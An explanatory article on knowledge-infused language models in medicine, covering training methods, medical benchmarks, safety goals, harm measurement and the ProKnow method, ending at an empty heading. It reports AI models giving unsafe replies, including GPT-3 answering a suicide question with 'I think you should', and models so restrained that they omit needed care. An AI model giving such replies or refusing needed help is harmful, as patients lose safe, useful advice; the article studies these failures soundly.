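# Clinically valid and safe outputs from knowledge-infused language models in healthcare: what goals to encode and how to verify them

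## What is a knowledge-infused language model, and why use one in healthcare?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, and both doctors and patients ask them medical questions. Developers of a knowledge-infused language model also use explicit, curated knowledge to shape what the model learns or how it answers. In medicine, that knowledge may be a table of drug interactions, a database of diseases and their treatments, a clinical guideline or a screening questionnaire. Anyone who doubts an entry in one of these sources can look it up. A fact that the model has absorbed from ordinary text is much harder to find because it is spread across billions of numbers inside the program.

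A 70-year-old man with heart failure might take spironolactone, a drug that makes the kidneys hold on to potassium. His blood pressure is still too high, so his doctor prescribes lisinopril. He asks a chatbot about lisinopril but doesn't mention the spironolactone. The chatbot replies that lisinopril relaxes the blood vessels, that most people take it once a day, and that it can cause a dry cough and some dizziness at first.

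All of that is true, but lisinopril raises potassium too, and together the two drugs can raise it enough to disturb the heart's rhythm, especially in someone whose kidneys work poorly. Doctors do combine them to treat heart failure, and then check potassium and kidney function with blood tests over the following weeks. The chatbot should have asked what else the man takes and then told him about the blood tests. Checking the reply sentence by sentence would not reveal this omission, so a patient safety goal (a requirement that the output should not cause or allow avoidable harm) has to cover what an answer leaves out as well as what it asserts.

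### How a language model learns

Developers begin with next-word prediction. They run the model over an enormous quantity of text, compare its guess at each next word with the word that really followed, and adjust its internal numbers, or parameters (written θ), so that the real word becomes more probable. The quantity they try to make small is

loss(θ) = −Σ log p(next word | the words before it; θ),

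with the sum running over the whole text. Nothing in this formula measures truth or harm. It favours whatever people usually write about lisinopril, which is probably the cough more often than the spironolactone.

Next, during fine-tuning, the developers keep the same kind of loss but train the model to imitate good answers to a much smaller set of example questions. For instance, Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, fine-tuned a model on 19,660 multiple-choice medical questions with written-out reasoning. These examples show what a good answer looks like but not which bad answers are dangerous and which are merely clumsy, a distinction that matters in medicine.

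Preference training supplies some of that. It uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same question with one marked better, and developers adjust the model to favour the better kind. For the man on spironolactone, a pair might compare the reply above with one that asks about his other tablets. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, trains the model directly on such pairs. The medical model Med42 v2-70B was trained this way, according to *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*.

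In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a scorer gives each one a number, the reward. Training then pushes the parameters towards answers that score well. With q for a question, y for an answer and R(y) for its reward, the developers try to maximise

J(θ) = E[R(y)],

the average reward over all the questions and all the answers the model might write to them. The scorer can be a second model that has learned from human ratings, a program that compares the answer with a key, or a lookup in a medical database. Training raises whatever the scorer measures. If the scorer counts true statements about lisinopril, the reply that leaves out potassium earns full marks.

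### Where medical knowledge is written down

Much curated medical knowledge is stored in knowledge graphs, databases in which each fact links two things. A fact is written as a triple of head, relation and tail, such as "ibuprofen, interacts with, warfarin". Guidelines and questionnaires are structured differently because they contain conditions and steps in a set order.

| Store | What it holds | An entry of the kind it can express | What such an entry lacks |
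| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UMLS (Unified Medical Language System), from the US National Library of Medicine | Terms from many medical vocabularies, with synonyms joined and relations between concepts | Spironolactone may treat heart failure | Dose, strength of evidence, the individual patient |
| SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for health records | Clinical concepts in a hierarchy, with relations that define them | Viral pneumonia is a kind of infectious pneumonia | Advice on what to do |
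| DrugBank | Drugs, their targets in the body and their interactions | Lisinopril with spironolactone raises the risk of high potassium | Whether the doctor intends the combination and is monitoring it |
| Clinical guidelines | Recommendations, with the conditions under which they apply | Check potassium and kidney function before starting lisinopril and again soon after | A form that a computer can apply without interpretation |
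| PHQ-9 and GAD-7 | Fixed questions and scoring rules for depression and anxiety | A total of 10 or more calls for a closer assessment | A diagnosis, or the reason for the symptoms |

The man's case draws on several rows. An interaction table supplies the warning, but a warning alone could frighten him off a combination that his doctor chose for good reason. The guideline adds the useful advice to take both and have the blood tests.

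The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 questionnaires illustrate process knowledge, the ordered steps that clinicians follow. The PHQ-9 asks how often nine symptoms of depression have troubled the person over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 does the same for seven symptoms of anxiety, with a maximum of 21. The ninth PHQ-9 question concerns thoughts of death or self-harm. A clinician follows up a positive answer to it whatever the total, a rule that a model could miss even if it can recite all nine questions.

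### Where the knowledge can enter

*Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) surveys the methods used in medicine and other fields and compares their drawbacks. The oldest method is to train the model on text that contains the knowledge. The developers of PMC-LLaMA, an early medical model, continued next-word training on 4.9 million biomedical articles. Such a model answers quickly because it does not look anything up, but updating its knowledge requires another round of training, which can overwrite old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

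A second route is to add knowledge inside the model. Developers can freeze the original parameters θ and train a small added module, called an adapter, with its own parameters φ. The answer is then y = M(x; θ, φ), where M is the model and x is the question. Training takes little compute and the model mostly keeps its general abilities, but the quality of the module is limited by its training data.

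Retrieval leaves the parameters alone. When a question arrives, the system searches an outside knowledge base K and passes what it finds to the model along with the question:

y = M(x, r(x, K); θ),

where r is the search. Correcting a fact now means editing K, with no retraining. The weak point is r. The man's question contains the word "lisinopril" and nothing else to search on, so the system may fetch a long list of interactions with no means of telling which one concerns him. Developers can also write instructions into the prompt, such as an order to ask about current medicines before discussing a new one. Song and colleagues count this as a separate method, prompt optimisation, and note that it mainly draws out knowledge the model already has.

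Knowledge can also enter in two places outside their four categories. It can supply the training signal, when developers use a drug table or a graph to decide which answer in a preference pair is better or how much reward to give an answer. It can also drive an answer-time check, in which rules, retrieval or a second model test each output before anyone acts on it. For example, a hospital could hold back any message about lisinopril to a patient whose record lists spironolactone unless the message mentions a potassium test. Such a rule catches only the omission it was written to catch.

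Some papers still use an older vocabulary for knowledge infusion. In 2019, *Shades of Knowledge-Infused Learning for Enhancing Deep Learning*, by Amit Sheth, Manas Gaur and colleagues, distinguished shallow, semi-deep and deep infusion. According to *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks* (2021), shallow infusion puts simple knowledge about words into word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. Semi-deep infusion guides learning through attention, the mechanism by which a network gives some words more weight than others, or through learnable constraints. Deep infusion matches layers of knowledge, from concrete to abstract, with layers of the network.

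Four years later, *Knowledge-Infused Self Attention Transformers* (Roy, Zi and colleagues, 2023) gave the term a more mechanical meaning for the transformer, the design behind current language models. The method turns a knowledge graph into one vector per concept and a matrix of similarities between those vectors. The shallow version adds the vectors to the representations in the network's first block. The semi-deep version also adds the matrix to that block's attention weights, and the deep version does both in every block. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 72.3% without infusion, 75.3% with the shallow version, 82.1% with the semi-deep and 88.5% with the deep. The graphs held everyday and dictionary knowledge and the tasks were in general English, so the result is little evidence about medicine. The three levels also describe only how far into the network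 the knowledge reaches, not how safe the answers are.

### The case for infusion, and the doubt about it

The argument for knowledge-infused models is that they offer control. A hospital that wants every patient on two potassium-raising drugs to be told about blood tests can write that requirement down, show it to a pharmacist, and change it when the guideline changes. Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023) argue this more generally in *Neurosymbolic AI*. They accept that next-word prediction on enough text might produce something like an internal model of the world, but they worry that nobody can inspect it well enough to rely on it. They argue that explicit knowledge lets an auditor trace a decision from input to output, and that knowledge graphs are easy to update.

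Their own analysis limits this claim, though. Once developers compress a graph into vectors and mix it into a network, the graph's full meaning is no longer explicit, and it is hard to tell whether a constraint survives through all the layers. The control a hospital gains therefore depends on where the knowledge enters the system. With retrieval or an answer-time check, a pharmacist can read the rule in force. With a training reward, the pharmacist can read the scorer, but only testing will show what the model learned from it. In every case, the encoded knowledge may be wrong or out of date.

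One doubt about infusion is that it adds little, because large general models have already been trained on the textbooks, guidelines and drug labels. Recent comparisons mostly test this indirectly, because they use medically tuned models, which are general models that developers have trained further on medical text and questions, with or without a curated source. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on 30 open medical benchmarks and ranked them by a weighted win rate, which is roughly how often a model outscores the others. The results below compare four of the medical models with the general models they were built from, on tasks with a checkable answer.

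| Medical model | General parent | Parent's win rate | Medical model's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Baichuan-M2 | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M3 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 0.598 |

The comparison between Baichuan-M2 and its parent is partly unfair, because the parent lacks the training in step-by-step reasoning that the medical version received. Baichuan-M3, the largest of the four, gained nothing on the checkable tasks, although it beat its parent on open-ended questions, 0.568 to 0.516. General models scored highest on both kinds of task, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 0.663 on the checkable ones and GPT-5.2 at 0.639 on the open-ended ones. Medical tuning therefore usually improves a model, but a bigger general model usually does better still. Warner and colleagues acknowledge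 that their suite contains little evaluation of safety.

Narrower tests gave similar results. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), MedGemma scored 87.4% on multiple-choice recall, among the best results, but 81.7% on management plans and 87.7% on linked series of questions, where the leading general models reached about 96%. The HIV benchmark found that medical models other than MedGemma-27B did no better than several general ones. According to that paper, this does not show that medical tuning fails, because the models differed in age, size and training as well as in specialism. The MedGemma paper, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between MedGemma 4B and the most expensive model in its comparison, so a small medical model may be worth using even where it scores lower.

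Companies now sell specialised AI tools to doctors, and whether these outperform general models is hotly disputed. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, July 2026) reports on a study led from NYU Langone in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two such tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Peer reviewers objected that the general models might have seen the public benchmark questions in training, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians and had 12 physicians judge the answers blind. The general models still did better, though the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi suggested to Spichak that their fluency may have helped. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, which the lead researcher rejected. A later preprint found OpenEvidence ahead, but the company had helped to develop and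 carry out the data collection and had paid the physicians who rated the answers. Ghassemi thinks there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

Kansal and Jha come closest to testing infusion itself. They used a knowledge graph based on UMLS to build questions and rewards, then trained a relatively small model, with 14 billion parameters, on them. It answered 83.6% of 3,675 held-out questions correctly, against 76.0% for a version with fine-tuning alone, and it beat both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the questions that required the longest chains of facts. The training and test questions relied on separate facts, but both sets were generated from the same graph by the same method, and the reward came from that graph too. This is circular evaluation, which means judging a model by the same source of knowledge that it was trained to satisfy. The model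 may reason better about medicine, or it may have learned how this graph links its facts, which the general models had no chance to learn.

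## What should "clinically valid" and "safe" mean as goals for a model?

A high score on questions drawn from a knowledge graph matters little to patients unless the questions measure something important to their care. Developers usually say they want "clinically valid" and "safe" answers, but both terms are too broad to test as they stand. An answer is clinically valid if it is correct by current medical evidence and right for this patient, at this time and in this setting. Safety is a separate goal, because an accurate answer can still be risky, as the chatbot's reply about lisinopril was, and a low-risk answer such as "Ask your doctor" rarely helps.

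### Goals that a clinician can test

The table breaks the two terms into seven narrower goals. Each comes with an answer to the same man that fails it.

| Goal | What a tester checks | An answer that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual correctness | Does each statement agree with current evidence? | "Lisinopril lowers potassium, so eat more bananas." |
| Fit to the patient | Does the advice hold for his age, illnesses and other drugs? | "Ibuprofen is fine for your sore knee." With heart failure and these two tablets, it could damage his kidneys. |
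| Completeness | Does the answer include everything whose absence could harm him? | An account of lisinopril that mentions the cough but no blood tests |
| Correct urgency | Does the advice match how soon he needs care? | He reports a swelling tongue, a rare and dangerous reaction to lisinopril, and the chatbot suggests raising it at his next appointment. |
| Adherence to procedure | Does the model take the required steps in the required order? | He says he has felt low for weeks, and the chatbot works through the PHQ-9 but skips the question on self-harm. |
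| Stated uncertainty | Does the confidence match the evidence? | "Your tiredness comes from the new tablet." It could also come from his heart or his potassium. |
| Referral or silence | Does the model hand over when it lacks the information or the authority to answer? | His home readings are high, and the chatbot tells him to double the dose without knowing his potassium. |

Most medical benchmarks mainly test factual correctness, and models still fail at it when a question contains a trap. *MHB* (Lu, Liu et al., 2026) tested models on 4,695 items designed to expose hallucinations, which are confident statements with no basis in fact. Sixty licensed physicians validated the items. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model and the best one tested, had a hallucination rate of 29.1%. Every model struggled with fabricated medical data and nonexistent guidelines, though newer models may do better. A good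 answer to a question about a nonexistent guideline is that the model knows of no such guideline, so these traps test stated uncertainty as much as knowledge.

The goals can also conflict. Listing possible causes meets the goal of stating uncertainty, but a man whose tongue is swelling needs to read "call an ambulance" first. Someone who has just disclosed a plan for suicide should not have to finish a questionnaire, even if the model is asking the questions in the correct order. Developers can train a model to ask questions in a safe order, as they do with ProKnow, but they also have to decide when the model should depart from that order.

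### The CREST definitions

Gaur and Sheth (2023), in *Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems*, proposed four goals specifically for knowledge-infused models: consistency, reliability, user-level explainability and safety. They call the framework CREST, where the T stands for the trust that meeting these goals should build.

They define a consistent model as one that gives the same response however users phrase a question, as long as the facts, context and intent stay the same. Their test of GPT-3.5 shows why this matters. They gave the model an instruction about honest communication and a question from someone who wondered whether his panic attacks made him a bad boyfriend. The model reassured him at first, but after they reworded the question, it told him that of course he was a bad partner. Six of 20 attempts produced an unsafe reply.

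But deciding which questions are equivalent takes clinical judgement. Gaur and Sheth treat a question about taking sedatives to cope with relationship problems as equivalent to "Should I take Xanax?", and criticise ChatGPT for answering the two differently. Xanax is a sedative, but the shorter question might come from someone who already takes it every day on prescription. ChatGPT's direct "No" to that question could lead such a person to stop suddenly, which can cause seizures.

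In CREST, reliability is how far a person can trust what the model writes. Gaur and Sheth propose measuring it as the agreement between several models, using kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They borrow the idea from human annotation, where researchers don't rely on a single annotator. But most language models are trained on much the same text, so they are likely to share mistakes. If three models all leave out the potassium test, they still agree perfectly. CREST also rewards the models for matching the same outside knowledge, which would make them agree more often, even where that knowledge is wrong.

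User-level explainability means giving clinicians and patients explanations they can understand and act on, such as the PHQ-9 questions that a person's words appear to answer. Gaur and Sheth hope that such explanations will reduce the need for people to check the output. Checking less would be dangerous if the explanation were clear but the advice wrong. They accept that an explainable system may be unsafe, and that an explanation produced after the fact may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

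For safety, they ground each answer in domain knowledge and make the model follow expert-written rules or guidelines. They argue that rules taken from questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 tend to be both helpful and harmless, "avoiding tricky trade-off situations". However, scoring the PHQ-9 involves a trade-off. If clinicians used a cut-off lower than 10, they would miss fewer people with depression but call in more people without it.

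A model could satisfy all four definitions and still give advice that is wrong for the patient. Suppose a 26-year-old woman scores 16 on the PHQ-9 and a chatbot advises her to ask her doctor for an antidepressant. The chatbot gives the same advice however she words her messages, other models agree, the explanation cites her score, and the advice follows a guideline for depression. But she had an episode of mania two years ago. The PHQ-9 has no question about mania, and in someone with bipolar disorder, an antidepressant taken alone can trigger another episode. To catch this error, CREST needs at least two more goals: fit to the patient and completeness.

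The evidence for the framework is also thin. Gaur and Sheth tested it on PRIMATE, a collection of online posts labeled with the PHQ-9 questions each post answers. Their system did 6% better than GPT-3.5 at predicting those labels and 21% better on a measure of how closely its questions resembled the PHQ-9's. The 21% result is circular because they used the PHQ-9 both to guide the system and to score it.

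### Facts that should and should not change the answer

A consistency goal needs to list the facts that should not change a model's answer. Race is an obvious candidate when the rest of the case is identical. A team that included Aidong Zhang of the University of Virginia tested this with MedGuard, a benchmark it described in *Communications Medicine*. *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that MedGuard contains 1,000 expert-verified questions on fairness, privacy, resilience, robustness and truthfulness. They test, for instance, whether a model reveals confidential information, copes with a misspelling in a record, or challenges a user's false claim instead of agreeing.

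All 16 models tested, both general and medical, did better on ordinary medical knowledge than on MedGuard. To test equity, MedGuard uses sets of cases that differ only in sex, race or ethnicity. Fifty questions asked models to predict the patient's risk of death, and another 50 asked them to predict healthcare costs. A model passed if its prediction stayed the same across the cases in a set. The average score for race equity was 0.11, the lowest in the benchmark, and no model exceeded 0.5. Five medical professionals answered 200 of the questions and on average beat the four models chosen for comparison, most clearly on fairness and resistance to manipulation. Instructing models to behave safely helped only a little, and not reliably.

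The equity scores show that the models' predictions are unstable, but the pass rule doesn't separate appropriate differences in predictions from inappropriate ones. Women live longer than men on average, so an accurate mortality prediction may differ by sex. A prediction of healthcare costs could also be accurate and differ by race, because patients have unequal access to care, but it would be a bad basis for deciding who receives treatment. Clinicians therefore have to specify, for each use, which differences between patients should affect the model's predictions.

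### Measuring harm

Safety specialists commonly treat harm as severity multiplied by likelihood. For an answer y,

expected harm(y) = Σ pₖ(y) × sₖ,

where k runs over the things that could go wrong, pₖ(y) is the probability that the answer leads to each of them, and sₖ is how bad it would be. Suppose a chatbot fails to mention lisinopril's cough, and 10 patients in 100 then spend a worried week, a mild harm with a severity of 1. That comes to 10 points per 100 patients. If it fails to mention the blood tests and one patient in 100 develops a dangerous potassium level, with a severity of 24, the total is 24 points. The rarer failure is the worse one. These figures are invented, and real probabilities are hard to obtain because they depend on whether a nurse or pharmacist catches the problem in time.

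Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, applied this approach to clinical notes written by language models, grading each error with a risk matrix. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% across 12,999 clinician-annotated sentences. About 44% of the hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review, found that only six of its studies (20%) had analysed failures at all, and only one had examined the risk to patients.

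Other comparisons also find more omissions than fabrications. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* examined ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. GPT-5.1 made an average of 1.45 omissions per record and DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.62, compared with 0.68 for physicians. The physicians fabricated details about as often as the models did, roughly once in every four records. For emergency stroke treatment, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports an omission rate of 38.5% and a hallucination rate of 33.6% for a single model. Using several cooperating models reduced these rates to 24.5% and 20.6%.

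Many omissions do no harm. In a hospital trial reported by TechTarget, physicians who gave safety feedback on 100 AI-written discharge summaries found omissions in 25% and hallucinations in 2%, but rated 88% of the summaries as having no potential for harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also found a low average potential for harm. But a low average doesn't rule out a dangerous omission, such as a blood thinner left out of one summary, which a reader can easily miss.

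### Harm from advice on real consultations

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how severe such errors could be. They took 100 cases from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist about a real patient. The cases span ten specialties and keep much of the uncertainty of the original messages. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and physicians reduced these to 4,249 distinct options, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians then independently rated every option on a nine-point scale, which combines whether the benefit outweighs the harm with how severe the harm would be if a doctor wrongly took the action or wrongly left it out. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed.

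In the first version of the study, which covered 31 models, the best model made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases and the worst in 22.2%. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors. This is partly due to the mix of cases, because omissions also made up 63.9% of the severe errors from a program that picked options at random. Another program, which only reassured every patient, made a severe error in about 29% of cases, more than any real model. Ten internists worked through 30 of the cases without AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than they did on safety, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower.

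Wu and colleagues revised the study in 2026 and tested 20 language models and four clinical tools. Severe harm now occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. The clinical tools, which retrieve medical sources before they answer, outperformed the general models, the opposite of what the NYU Langone group found. The general models needed a prompt asking for a complete plan to perform best, and the clinical tools did not, so some of the tools' advantage may come from their instructions rather than the knowledge they retrieve.

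These rates all describe harm that reviewers predicted from written advice; nobody followed the patients to see what happened. The cases are also mildly puzzling outpatient problems, so the rates may not apply to a hospital ward or a routine visit.

### Which goals should be hard constraints

Developers who train or judge a model on a single score usually let one merit offset another. Rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points, add up the merits of an answer in this way. A simple version is

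score(y) = usefulness(y) − λ × harm(y),

where λ is the price that the developers put on harm. However high they set λ, some amount of usefulness will make up for a dangerous error. A hard constraint removes that possibility. The developers maximise usefulness only among systems that satisfy

P(violation) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest rate of violations that clinicians will accept. If a system exceeds ε, no amount of helpfulness elsewhere makes it acceptable.

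A total score can hide a weakness, as results from a Dutch hospital illustrate. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were AI-generated. The AI-generated summaries were less complete, with a median of 4.5 out of 5 against 5, and more concise by the same margin. Both kinds had a median total of 14 out of 15. Yet both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI-generated ones, and they rejected 3.1% of the AI-generated ones.

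Wu and colleagues have used both kinds of scoring. In the first version, they gave each case a safety score of

1 − min(w, Σ wₕcₕ) / w,

where cₕ is the number of errors at each level of severity h, wₕ is the weight for that level, and w is the weight of a severe error. One severe error brings the case down to zero, whatever else the model got right. The main score in the revised version is an average of precision (how much of the advice was appropriate) and recall (how much of the appropriate advice the model gave). Mild, moderate and severe harms carry weights of 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, so they do not express a clinical judgement that 24 mild harms equal one severe harm. The right drug at the wrong dose earns half credit. That may be reasonable for comparing general advice, but as written it would give half marks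 to a tenfold overdose, unless the case happened to list the overdose as a harmful option.

A requirement is a good candidate for a hard constraint if violating it could cause severe harm, clinicians can state the forbidden or required action exactly, and legitimate exceptions are rare. Such constraints would forbid recommending a dose above the maximum for the patient's kidney function, failing to follow up when a patient answers yes to a question about self-harm, and inventing an allergy or test result. Brevity, tone and the number of unlikely diagnoses to mention can be traded off against other goals. Urgency and completeness need both hard constraints and trade-offs. For example, a swelling tongue should always lead to emergency advice, but how urgently to treat a three-day cough is a matter of judgement.

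Training alone cannot guarantee any of this because it only makes violations less likely. A check at answer time can block a violation outright if the system has the facts it needs to apply the rule.

### The cost of excess caution

A model can obey almost any list of prohibitions by refusing to answer. The NOHARM results show why that isn't safe, since the program that only reassured people was predicted to cause more harm than any of the models. Wu and colleagues also measured restraint, or how far a model avoids recommending actions of doubtful value. Safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint. OpenAI's o3-mini, the most restrained model, recommended every important action in only 28.2% of cases. GPT-5 also started out restrained, and it became safer when the prompt made it less so. The same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started out less restrained, more dangerous. An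 instruction to avoid harm above all else can therefore make one model safer and another less safe.

Public symptom advice has a similar problem with emergency visits. Suppose 10,000 people consult a symptom checker and 100 of them have an emergency. A moderately cautious version sends 95 of those 100 to hospital, along with 10% of everyone else, which is 990 needless visits. A more cautious version sends 99 of the 100, along with 30% of everyone else, which is 2,970 needless visits. It finds four more emergencies but adds 1,980 needless visits, or 495 for each extra emergency found. These visits lengthen the wait for people who really are ill. The NOHARM raters did not count this kind of harm, because their instructions covered only medical harm to the patient in the case.

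In hospitals, excess caution leads to alert fatigue. If software interrupts a heart failure doctor every time they deliberately prescribe spironolactone with lisinopril, the doctor learns to dismiss the warning without reading it, even when the patient's potassium is already high. A better rule would suppress the warning when the record shows a recent normal potassium result and a scheduled repeat test.

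### Thresholds for four applications

Someone has to decide how many needless visits are acceptable to catch one emergency, and clinicians disagree. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, the kappa for clinicians' ratings of safety was only 0.44 to 0.50, lower than for the other qualities they rated. The paper suggests that they differed in their tolerance of risk and in how much cautionary wording they expected. One expert's threshold is therefore partly a matter of temperament. The developer is poorly placed to decide alone, because it does not live with the consequences of a missed emergency or a crowded waiting room. The people in the right-hand column below either live with those consequences or are responsible for people who do. The choice also depends on the setting, which regulators treat as part of a product's intended use.

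| Application | Leading goal | Worst failure | Who should set the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depression screening | Adherence to procedure | A person discloses thoughts of suicide and nobody follows up | Mental health clinicians and people who have had depression, with the service that receives the referrals |
| Drug-dose support | Factual correctness and fit to the patient | A dangerous dose that looks normal | The hospital's pharmacists and prescribers |
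| Discharge summaries | Completeness | The family doctor never learns of a stopped drug or a test result still to come | The hospital doctors who sign the summaries and the family doctors who rely on them |
| Public symptom advice | Correct urgency | The system tells someone with an emergency to stay at home | Emergency and primary care doctors with patient representatives, under a public health body |

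Medical advice given directly to the public calls for a particularly low tolerance of error because no clinician reads it first and so many people seek it. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbot responses to real patients' questions unsafe. At 5%, a service that answers a million questions a month would give 50,000 unsafe answers each month.

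## How can a clinical procedure be built into training?

Adherence to procedure is one of the easier goals to turn into a training signal, because a questionnaire already specifies what to ask and often in what order. Sheth, Gaur and colleagues (2022), in *Process Knowledge-Infused AI*, argued that a knowledge graph cannot supply that order. A graph can link anxiety to poor sleep, but it does not specify that a model should ask whether someone feels anxious before asking what they have tried for it. They proposed rules that order questions by type, starting with a yes-or-no question and moving on to frequency, causes, remedies and then other effects.

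In *ProKnow*, Roy, Gaur and colleagues (2023) turned these rules into a dataset and a method for generating follow-up questions about depression and anxiety. They were worried by a reply GPT-3 gave when Nabla, a French health technology company, tried it out for preventive care. Asked "Should I kill myself?", it replied "I think you should".

### The ProKnow data

Each entry in the dataset has a questionnaire item, a list of follow-up questions, and a tag and rank for each follow-up. The tag gives the type of question and the rank gives its place in the sequence. This is the entry for the first GAD-7 item, "Feeling nervous, anxious, or on edge":

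| Rank | Tag | Follow-up question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes/no | Do you feel nervous, anxious or on edge? |
| 2 | Degree or frequency | How likely are you to feel this way? |
| 3 | Causes | Any ideas on what may be causing this? |
| 4 | Remedies | Have you tried any remedies to feel less nervous? |
| 5 | Other symptoms or information | Are you also feeling any other symptoms, such as jitters or dread? |

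Roy and colleagues collected 120 follow-up questions for each of the 16 items in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 from the "People also ask" boxes on Google and Bing. Students with experience of mental health research cut these to about 640, and psychiatrists judged which were relevant and in what order to ask them. In the first round, agreement on relevance, measured with kappa, was about 0.72, which the team considered too low. Agreement on order, measured with a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.68. A senior psychiatrist then wrote guidance based on the SCID, a structured interview for diagnosing mental disorders, and the students collected a new set of questions. Agreement rose to 0.805 and 0.811 for relevance, and to 0.733 and 0.748 for order.

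The journal version and the preprint of *ProKnow* differ, so it is unclear whose agreement the figures measure. In the journal version, one senior psychiatrist worked with two residents, and each pair of figures gives the senior's agreement with one resident and then with the other. The preprint describes two senior and two resident psychiatrists, and reports the same figures as agreement between the seniors and between the residents.

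A paraphrasing model then expanded the dataset to 800,000 entries, an average of 1,250 for each question the psychiatrists had seen. The agreement scores apply only to the original questions.

### Choosing the next question

An ordinary language model would pick the follow-up question that is most probable given the previous one. ProKnow adds three more scores to that probability and picks the candidate with the highest total. If the total falls below a threshold, training penalises the model for the question.

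Suppose the system has two candidates for opening the GAD-7 item above, "Do you feel nervous often?" and "Do you feel anxious about something?" The first is more probable, but it has the frequency tag and a yes-or-no question should come first, so the tag-and-rank score shifts the choice to the second. The knowledge score, which measures how similar a candidate is to a mental health knowledge base, ranks "Do you feel anxious or nervous?" above the vaguer "Do you feel afraid of something?" The lexicon score compares the candidate with a "safety lexicon", a list of terms that clinicians associate with depression or anxiety. This makes the model less likely to ask questions such as "Did you check your dopamine?", because dopamine isn't on the list.

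At least, that is how the examples behave. The printed algorithm selects the question that has the *least* overlap with the lexicon, even though the text describes the listed terms as safe. Run literally, it would prefer the question about dopamine. The tag-and-rank score has a similar problem. It maximises the difference

TR(next question) − TR(previous question),

and if TR is simply the rank, the biggest difference after question 1 comes from jumping straight to question 5. The code presumably does something more sensible, but a hospital that rebuilt the method from the paper could end up with the opposite of what it wanted. The published extract of the lexicon also needs checking, since it files "melancholy" and "feeling blue" under anxiety and "petrified" and "on edge" under depression.

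### Three measures and their results

Roy and colleagues designed three measures with clinicians. "Average unsafe matches" is, despite its name, a count of the words and phrases in a question that do *not* match the safety lexicon, so lower is better. "Average knowledge context matches" reflects how closely the content of a question matches the stored medical concepts, on a scale from 1 to 3, where higher is better. Rank error compares the order of the questions with the order in the data:

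rank error = Σ (R(xᵢ) − i)² / n,

where xᵢ is the question asked in position i, R(xᵢ) is the position it should have had, and n is the number of questions. Swapping the first two of four questions gives (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The stated range is 0 to 1, but asking all four in reverse order gives 5.

The team tested four models with and without the three added scores. T5 is a general text model from Google, and the team designed the two QG models itself.

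| Model | Unsafe matches, without and with | Knowledge matches, without and with | Rank error, without and with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain transformer | 2.2, 0.306 | 1.0, 1.522 | 0.0134, 0.0001 |
| Fine-tuned T5 | 2.0, 0.171 | 1.0, 1.412 | 0.008, 0.0001 |
| QG-LSTM | 1.167, 0.106 | 1.0, 1.123 | 0.007, 0.0005 |
| QG-Transformer | 1.32, 0.133 | 1.0, 1.273 | 0.006, 0.0007 |

All the improvements were statistically significant except the gains in knowledge matches for the two QG models. The questions were safe, explainable and consistent with the guidelines in 82% of cases. The other 18% failed, mostly because the system misjudged the rank of an unfamiliar phrasing. For example, it gave "Do you feel nervous?" rank 2, but a plain yes-or-no question should have rank 1.

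One of the examples of success is also odd, because neither version of the model asks about the problem the user raised. He says he has trouble concentrating when he reads the newspaper or watches television. The fine-tuned T5 model responds with four questions about sleep, and with ProKnow added, it asks four better-ordered questions about sleep. Poor sleep can harm concentration, but rank error does not measure whether the model asks about the concentration problem itself.

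### Are the questions "89% safer"?

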